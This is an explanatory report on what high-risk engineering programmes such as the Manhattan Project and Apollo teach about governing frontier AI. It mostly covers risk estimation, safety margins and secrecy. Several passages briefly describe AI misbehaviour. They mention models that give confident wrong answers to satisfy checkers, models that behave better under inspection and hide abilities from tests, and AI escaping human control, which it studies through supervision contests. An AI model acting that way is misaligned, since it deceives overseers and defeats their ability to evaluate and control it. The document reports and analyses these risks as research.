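# Lessons from high-risk engineering programmes for governing advanced AI development

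## The comparison between AI development and large state technology programmes

Since the 1940s, governments have set out several times to build a dangerous technology quickly. The United States made an atomic bomb in about three years, landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set that goal, and in 2020 helped drug companies bring vaccines for a new virus into use in under a year. The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face some of the same difficulties. The possible harm is large, nobody has done the work before, and rivals are close behind.

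Both people who worry about AI and people who want it sooner have looked to older state technology programmes for lessons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for an AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common enough that a scholarly review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is devoted to them. People can choose from so many historical episodes that they can find support for almost any conclusion about AI, so the comparison needs some rules.

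### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers train a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers, called its weights, until its outputs improve, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They still understand little of how the finished weights produce a given answer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, and the work of building them. In late 2026, frontier models write software, work on hard problems in mathematics and science, and act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Several developers are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

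Lawmakers needed a more precise criterion than "most capable", so California's legislators set a computing threshold in 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Private companies do most AI development. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and the developers of several of the largest no longer disclose the models' training code, size or training time. Investors supply much of the money. Anthropic, a leading developer, raised a record $81.3 billion in a share offering completed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, according to the historian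 Alex Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), which is more than $30 billion at today's prices.

Most of the fears about frontier AI concern misuse, misalignment or war. Misuse means that a person tells the system to do damage its developer did not intend, such as attacking the computers that run a power grid. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose confident answers satisfy its human checkers although the model knows they are wrong. California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" to cover both dangers. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out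 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

People fear that an AI race could lead to war because one state might get far ahead of the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but it also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. One is that policymakers may dismiss very powerful AI as science fiction and so never fear a rival's lead. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the question as "genuinely open". It says the answer depends on whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, whether the competition is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation, and whether racing ends in war or in stable deterrence.

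Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also describe mistakes, in which the system does harm without realising it. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, because nobody is working against the engineers. Most accidents in the older programmes were mistakes of this kind. Unlike a rocket seal, however, an AI model sometimes behaves better when it is being inspected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

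### The programmes

In this comparison, a high-risk programme is one that could do severe harm, whose staff have little earlier experience to draw on, and that works to a deadline with public money. Frontier AI clearly has the first two features. Its deadlines come from competitors rather than a president or a war, and its money comes largely from investors, which affects who can order a halt.

Some of the historical cases were crash programmes, projects given exceptional money and priority so that they would finish quickly. The Manhattan Project (1942–1945) is the standard example. Apollo (1961–1972) made its first Moon landing in July 1969, two and a half years after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed several Covid-19 vaccines at once, and regulators authorised the first that December.

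The other programmes ran for decades and mostly offer evidence about how organisations live with a hazard. The Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and killed fourteen astronauts in two accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. Civil nuclear power also dates from the 1950s, and its accidents include Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). The wider mobilisation of science in the Second World War and the space race of the 1950s and 1960s are relevant instead as the best-known cases in which urgency seems to have made technology advance faster.

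### Three separate questions

Arguments from these cases tend to run three questions together, and the answers need not agree.

1. Do the risk methods transfer? Methods are ways to find, estimate and reduce danger, such as a staged series of tests or a calculation of accident probability.
2. Do the institutions transfer? Institutions settle who may use the methods, who checks the result, and who can stop the work when the result is bad.
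3. Does pressure speed up technical progress? A programme may finish early because urgency made people more inventive. It may also finish early because a government bought more of everything, or because the science was ready and somebody was going to use it soon anyway.

California's law requires safety paperwork similar to the nuclear industry's, but it does not require a licence from a regulator. Large developers must publish a framework that sets out how they assess catastrophic risk, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery. But the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and decides whether to release the model.

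### The vocabulary of risk

In safety engineering, a safety margin is capacity or strength beyond what the calculations require, which engineers include to allow for errors and unexpected conditions. A beam that must carry ten tonnes but can carry thirty has a large safety margin.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that would lead to it. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and each fails to start once in a thousand emergencies. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million emergencies. Now suppose that one emergency in ten thousand involves a flood that disables both. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times higher. The flood is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards meant to be independent. AI developers who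 combine safeguards face the same problem. If one model monitors another and both learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot, and multiplying their error rates would then greatly understate the chance that both fail.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two forms for misuse risk. Developers can argue that the model lacks the ability to do the harm. If it has the ability, they can argue that testers playing the attacker tried hard to get past the safeguards, and that the results show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues concede that the second form is incomplete, because researchers cannot yet convert the difficulty of an attack into a level of overall risk.

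Normalisation of deviance is an organisation's gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. An independent technical authority controls the safety requirements and can refuse exceptions to them, and it does not answer to those responsible for schedule and cost. A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

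Parallel development means pursuing several routes or stages at once instead of one after another. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, and economists commonly use it to measure technical efficiency. A national AI project is a proposed programme, led or controlled by a government, to build the most advanced AI.

### A test for each lesson

Anyone applying a historical practice to AI first needs to check whether the practice caused the good result, what conditions it depended on, and whether AI development meets those conditions.

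In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew had taken off with the control surfaces locked, and Army pilots began using a written checklist before flying. The checklist very probably helped, since it named the step the crew had missed, although aircraft also improved over the same years. It depended on the fault being known, able to recur, and fixable by the crew on the spot. Part of AI developers' work meets these conditions. They know that outsiders may try to steal model weights and that a hurried team may skip a test before a release, and a checklist can catch such problems.

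Checklists guard only against failures that someone has anticipated. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Even a perfect checklist would only have confirmed that the crew had assembled the bomb as designed. New abilities sometimes appear in AI models without warning, so frontier developers are in the designers' position more often than airline pilots are. The aviation lesson therefore applies to routine release procedures but mostly not to discovering new dangers.

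In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. Nuclear controls, for instance, concentrated on things inspectors can track, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. The end products of AI development are digital, so the nuclear model applies only as far as somebody can find a physical counterpart to control.

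His genetics cases are especially useful because both involve a voluntary pause on research. In the 1970s biologists halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere kept to the halt until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on restrictions. Forty years later scientists called for a similar pause on editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped him, and leading scientists then disagreed about whether another moratorium would help. A voluntary pause seems to need a community that agrees on it and will enforce it, and it is doubtful that competing AI companies form one.

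Causation is the hardest of the three checks. Even in the case of Asilomar, the DNA research may have gone safely because of the restrictions or because the hazard was smaller than people had feared, and it is impossible to tell which from the good record alone. Nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without its secrecy. The next best evidence comes from comparing a single organisation before and after it changed a practice, or two similar programmes that differed in the practice. NASA ran both Apollo and the Shuttle, so comparing them can be more informative than studying either one alone.

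### The pull of famous successes

Most of the programmes people cite succeeded. Wellerstein collected calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements, and found that the phrase became more common in American books only after the fall of the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone calls for a new War on Cancer, because it looks like a failure. That programme made many cancers treatable, but cancer still kills large numbers of people.

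Studying only successful programmes can make a common practice look like a cause of success. In a hypothetical set of forty crash programmes, ten succeed, and staff work very long hours in thirty-six. A historian who studies only the ten successes finds long hours in nine and concludes that they help programmes succeed. But staff also worked long hours in twenty-seven of the thirty failures, which is the same proportion. The practice made no difference, and the historian could not have discovered this from the successes alone, however carefully they were studied.

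Comparing a successful programme with a single failed one shows less than it seems to. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay from 2026, compares NASA's long halt after the 1967 fire with a Soviet programme that pressed on and never reached the Moon. The halt may well have been essential, but the Soviet effort also differed in its funding, rockets and organisation, and two cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome.

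Luck also distorts the record. If a spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost on each flight, it still has about a 79% chance (0.99^24) of completing its first 24 flights safely. The Shuttle flew 24 missions before the Challenger accident. That clean record was very weak evidence that the risk was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, but a historian writing at that point could easily have presented the programme as a model.

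Disasters are also a selected sample. Investigators searched Challenger's history for ignored warnings because the shuttle had broken up. Nobody searches as hard through the files of programmes that had similar warnings, carried on, and never had an accident.

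## The Manhattan Project: how it judged dangers nobody had measured

When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, nobody had run a nuclear reactor or set off a nuclear explosion. The first reactor ran that December, and the first explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. With no accidents to count, the project's scientists had to calculate dangers from theory and allow for them with safety margins. In 1954 a careful calculation at Los Alamos, the project's former bomb laboratory, proved badly wrong.

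### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how to make a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat from splitting heavy nuclei in an atomic bomb makes light nuclei fuse and release much more energy. Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction in each patch of air set off the next, it would spread around the planet.

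Oppenheimer took the question by train to his superior, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed more experiments to be sure (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. In a 1991 interview, Bethe called the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer had soon agreed (reproduced in Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

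The argument against ignition starts from the fact that a nuclear fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. When two fuse, the fragments carry up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, millions of times what a chemical reaction between two molecules releases. The fragments hit other nuclei and heat them, but some of the energy also reaches the electrons in the hot gas. Fast electrons give off X-rays as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the nearby air.

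Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report, in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made two assumptions that favoured ignition: that two nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 million electronvolts. They then divided the rate of heat loss by the rate of heat production to get a "safety factor", which had to be above 1 for the fire to die out.

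The factor fell as the temperature rose, but it stayed above 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, as Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment that Horgan reprints, and the air would have to reach tens of billions of degrees for the factor to fall that far. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. Konopinski and his colleagues also found that a larger fireball would lose heat faster, because escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy.

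The three physicists allowed that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes this caveat and writes that the project went on to the Trinity test in spite of it. He has the order wrong, since the physicists finished the report a year after Trinity. But they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion at the time of the test either. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

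Everyone who checked the argument before Trinity worked for the project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, approves of the effort that leading scientists put into the question but criticises the conditions they worked in. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had reason to hope for an answer that let the bomb go ahead, since it would help their country. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough. Halting the American project would not have removed the danger, though, because if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German test could also have ignited the atmosphere.

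The physicists at Trinity joked about the danger that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Fermi offered bets on it. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a shorter flash, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Better checks came later. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. At about the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

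### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often give the chance of ignition as three in a million and credit the number to Compton. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton decided the project should continue only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The number was therefore a threshold for stopping. The scientists' estimate was supposedly lower, but Buck did not say by how much.

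Later writers have changed the number as well as its meaning. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives "one in three million", a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe rejected all of it. He wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. His position may have hardened over time. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the concerns of 1945.

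It is hard to see what calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. The energy-balance argument gives a ratio of heat loss to heat gain. If that ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the chance of ignition is zero unless the argument is wrong. To get a probability, the physicists would have needed to estimate how likely they were to be wrong, and there is no sign that anyone did.

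### Spare channels at Hanford

The project made plutonium for one of its two bomb designs in reactors at Hanford, Washington. Physicists in Chicago had calculated that each reactor needed about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, added channels in the corners of the graphite block, bringing the total to 2,004. Some of the physicists resented the delay and expense. DuPont's engineers were used to new plants behaving differently from the design calculations, and their adviser, the physicist John Wheeler, had warned that some product of fission might interfere with the reaction.

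Operators started the first full-size reactor in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, although they kept withdrawing the control rods that hold the reaction back, and within a day the reaction had stopped. Some hours later it resumed without any repair, then began to fade again.

Wheeler and Fermi found the cause from the timing. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more readily than any other nucleus then known. The chain reaction needed those neutrons to split more uranium nuclei, so it stopped as the xenon built up. The xenon then decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction could start again. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power to produce enough xenon for anyone to notice the problem.

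The operators solved the problem by loading DuPont's spare channels with uranium, which gave the reactor enough extra neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. Without the channels, the project would have had to rebuild the reactors or run them at much lower power, and the plutonium bomb would probably have come many months later.

This is an unusually clear case of a safety margin causing a good result. The margin worked without anyone foreseeing xenon, but only because the engineers knew the reactor might run short of neutrons and could easily correct an excess with the control rods. They were also lucky that this surprise shut the reactor down, which gave everyone time to work out what had happened.

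AI developers can keep a similar margin where they know what to measure. For instance, a company could stop developing a model well before its skill at cyberattacks reaches a level the company considers dangerous. For misalignment, nobody has found a quantity on which developers could keep such a margin.

### Castle Bravo and the reaction left out

The bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954, which far exceeded its predicted yield, used a fuel that combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The designers counted on lithium-6 to split when struck by neutrons and produce tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses very easily with deuterium. Before the test they removed much of the lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, which they believed was almost inert.

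But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium too. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield of 15 megatons was nearly twice the top of the range. Radiation from the test killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord uses this mistake to question how confident the scientists were in 1945. Los Alamos scientists had spent longer on the Bravo calculation than on the ignition problem, and by 1954 they knew much more about fusion. Because they still left out a reaction that mattered, he is reluctant to say that they had successfully managed the danger Teller noticed. He thinks the chance of a major error in a calculation of that kind should be below 1 per cent.

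The ignition calculation was less vulnerable to error than the later one for Bravo. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, and they got it wrong because they left out a reaction. The ignition calculation was meant to set an upper limit and assumed the worst about every known uncertainty, so it could tolerate fairly large errors. An upper limit still fails if the analysts overlook an entire process, so Ord's comparison holds on that point.

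### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really calculating the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability has another part:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 3 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the calculation is sound contributes 0.999 × 3 in a million, or almost exactly 3 in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 13 in a million, more than four times the calculated figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the calculation.

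More precise arithmetic barely helps, but a second argument that would still hold if the first failed can help a great deal. These invented cases all assume the same 1 in 100 chance of disaster if the reasoning fails.

| Case | Experts' figure, per million | Chance that the reasoning fails | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 13 |
| One argument that finds disaster impossible | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
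| Two fully independent arguments | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 |
| Two arguments that share an assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false | 3 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 4 |

The shared assumption in the last row resembles the common-cause failures described in the previous section. Breit's 1951 review reduced the chance of an arithmetic mistake or a badly chosen model, but it could do less to guard against an error in the nuclear theory that both groups used.

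Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its background theory can be inadequate, the model built from that theory can be inadequate, or the calculations can be wrong. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general physics but left a reaction out of their description of the bomb. To show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff make dosing errors in 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

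A close parallel to the ignition problem is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York state. Some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it estimated.

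The analysis did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since only people on surviving planets can observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is real, so the chance of harm if the argument is flawed is the hardest number in the formula to choose.

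For most risk estimates, uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a physicist who spoke of accelerator risks below 10^-40, a number so small that no human argument is reliable enough to justify it.

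Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but they reason that without any plausible mechanism, refusing to drop it is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Teller's question deserved a calculation because he had proposed a specific mechanism.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

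In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" before building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues define the constant as the probability that such an AI escapes human control. They note that informed people disagree widely about this probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks loss of control is the likely outcome, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the chance negligible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

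They also point out that a single figure is not enough if developers run the same risk repeatedly. If each attempt to control a new system has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently, and developers make one attempt a month, the chance of keeping control falls to half in just under six years.

The physicists of 1942 did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew from theory which quantities mattered and could set an upper limit on the one they lacked. No existing theory links anything that developers can measure in an AI model to the chance that it will escape control. Engels and colleagues hope to estimate that chance from contests in which one AI system supervises another that tries to defeat it. They concede that their present contests are simplified and that the AI systems deceive because they are instructed to. Fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace an accident back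 to the failure of particular parts, need failure rates that nobody has for misalignment. Häggström argues that ordinary testing is also incomplete, because testers cannot cover every situation a model will meet.

The flawed-argument formula makes very low estimates especially hard to believe. Suppose a company calculates a one in a million chance of losing control of its next model. If there is 1 chance in 10 that the company's argument is flawed, and 1 chance in 10 of losing control if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 100. The company's figure barely affects the result. High estimates are less affected by this problem, because a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate already near 10 per cent. The formula cannot settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun, which is about what to expect in the first place.

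There is still a good case for attempting the calculation. The philosopher Huw Price argues that people who manage risks usually have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he adds that there is no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. A company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a probability.

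Writing the reasoning down also shows what to measure next. Once the physicists had set out the ignition argument, they could see that the important missing quantity was the fusion rate of nitrogen, and Oak Ridge could measure it. An AI company that tried to calculate its Compton constant would have to name the assumptions that most affect the result, such as whether its tests would detect a model hiding its abilities. If the company published the calculation, outsiders could look for errors, as Tegmark and Bostrom did with the accelerator.

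Executives could quote the number and forget how weak its basis was, much as people still repeat Buck's figure despite every attempt to correct it. A range stated with its main assumptions would be harder to misuse than a single figure. Ord suggests two checks that the Manhattan Project could have run even in secret. One team would look for the strongest reasons not to proceed, and another would analyse the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. AI companies could do both now, and they have less excuse than a wartime project for keeping the results secret. Häggström would go further and require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

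People would still have to decide how large a risk to accept. Price uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because he thinks advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. His limit is 200,000 times higher than Price's, so the two could agree on the Compton constant and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

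## The Manhattan Project: organisation, secrecy and a race with Germany

People on the Manhattan Project accepted unmeasured dangers largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear led to very little for almost three years, but eventually to one of the largest industrial projects in history.

### From committee to crash programme

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which first met that October. The committee reported that a bomb was a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history. The work then stayed with the committee, which was badly run and poorly funded.

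British physicists made more progress. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Earlier estimates had run to tons. In July 1941 a British government committee called MAUD concluded that a bomb was practical, and the British sent its report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who led the American effort, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Both then pressed for a much larger American programme.

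In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the project, and it received top priority for supplies. Groves picked Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. According to Ord, the US government spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves took charge and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. American scientists were afraid of a German bomb in both periods, so fear alone did not make the work go quickly.

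### Several routes at once

Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two using a tiny difference in weight. The project tried several methods. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. Thermal diffusion uses a temperature difference to concentrate the lighter form, but only slightly. Late in the war the engineers realised that each method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, and they linked the plants in series.

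Meanwhile, the reactors at Hanford turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which is much easier to separate than uranium-235 but proved harder to use in a bomb. A uranium bomb could work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. In 1944, physicists found that reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would start the chain reaction too early in a gun. The alternative was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. An implosion bomb was extremely hard to design, but luckily some of the physicists had already been considering the idea.

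Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what each part had cost by the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million, 1940s prices) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge, including thermal diffusion | 199 | 11% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
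| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research, heavy water and overheads | 134 | 7% |

Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the project's money went on plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium. He thinks the project was arguably more one of industrial production than of science. Large companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, roughly one in 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about 500,000 people worked on the project in total.

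Parallel development suited a programme with plenty of money and little time. If implosion had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been available. But this backup was expensive, since the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Parallel development also failed to find the best method of enrichment. Engineers abandoned the centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, after mechanical trouble. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too soon.

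Early cost estimates were far too low. The MAUD committee estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) gives an early American estimate of $148 million for the whole project, which had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. Congressional leaders approved the money in February 1944 knowing almost nothing about what it was for.

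Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). About half of the spending up to August 1945, or roughly $0.9 billion, fell in 1944, when GDP was about $224 billion according to the US national accounts. Stine also gives 0.4 per cent. Ord gives that figure in one place and about a two-thousandth, or 0.05 per cent, in another, but the lower figure must be a slip.

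Ord's total of $1.83 billion contains a smaller error. It includes $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews, but Brookings gives that figure in 1996 dollars. In wartime dollars the sum was under $7 million, so the total should be about $1.76 billion. This correction hardly changes the peak share. The project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

### Compartmentalisation and its costs

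Groves relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own task. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. A careless or disloyal worker would therefore have little to reveal.

Secrecy had already slowed the work before Groves arrived. One group of American physicists had measured the nuclear properties of uranium while another worked on separating its isotopes. Members of the first group later complained that compartmentalisation had stopped anyone from combining the results and seeing that a small bomb was possible. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects freely, did see this. The complaint came from people who disliked the rules, and Briggs's handling of the MAUD report also caused delays, so compartmentalisation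 was probably only part of the cause.

Secrecy created a physical danger at Oak Ridge because the staff who purified uranium did not know what it was for. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never hold that much at once. But the officers did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes fission much more likely. A far smaller amount of uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. After a visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's staff and told him to insist that they could not run the plant safely without it. An AI developer that kept its training methods from its own safety staff would run a similar risk.

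Oppenheimer resisted compartmentalisation inside Los Alamos. He held weekly meetings where scientists could discuss the whole problem, because he thought they could not solve it otherwise. He was probably right, but this openness also meant that a spy at Los Alamos could learn a great deal.

### How Soviet spies got through

American secrecy worked against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came with the British delegation, gave Soviet agents detailed documents on the implosion bomb. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also passed on secrets from Los Alamos. A fourth spy there, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, through declassified files, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

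Compartmentalisation did not stop these men, because their jobs gave them authorised access to what they took. The Soviet Union was also an ally at the time, and its recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. Background checks were weak too. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a 1946 letter in which Groves admitted that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, mostly because he needed their skills.

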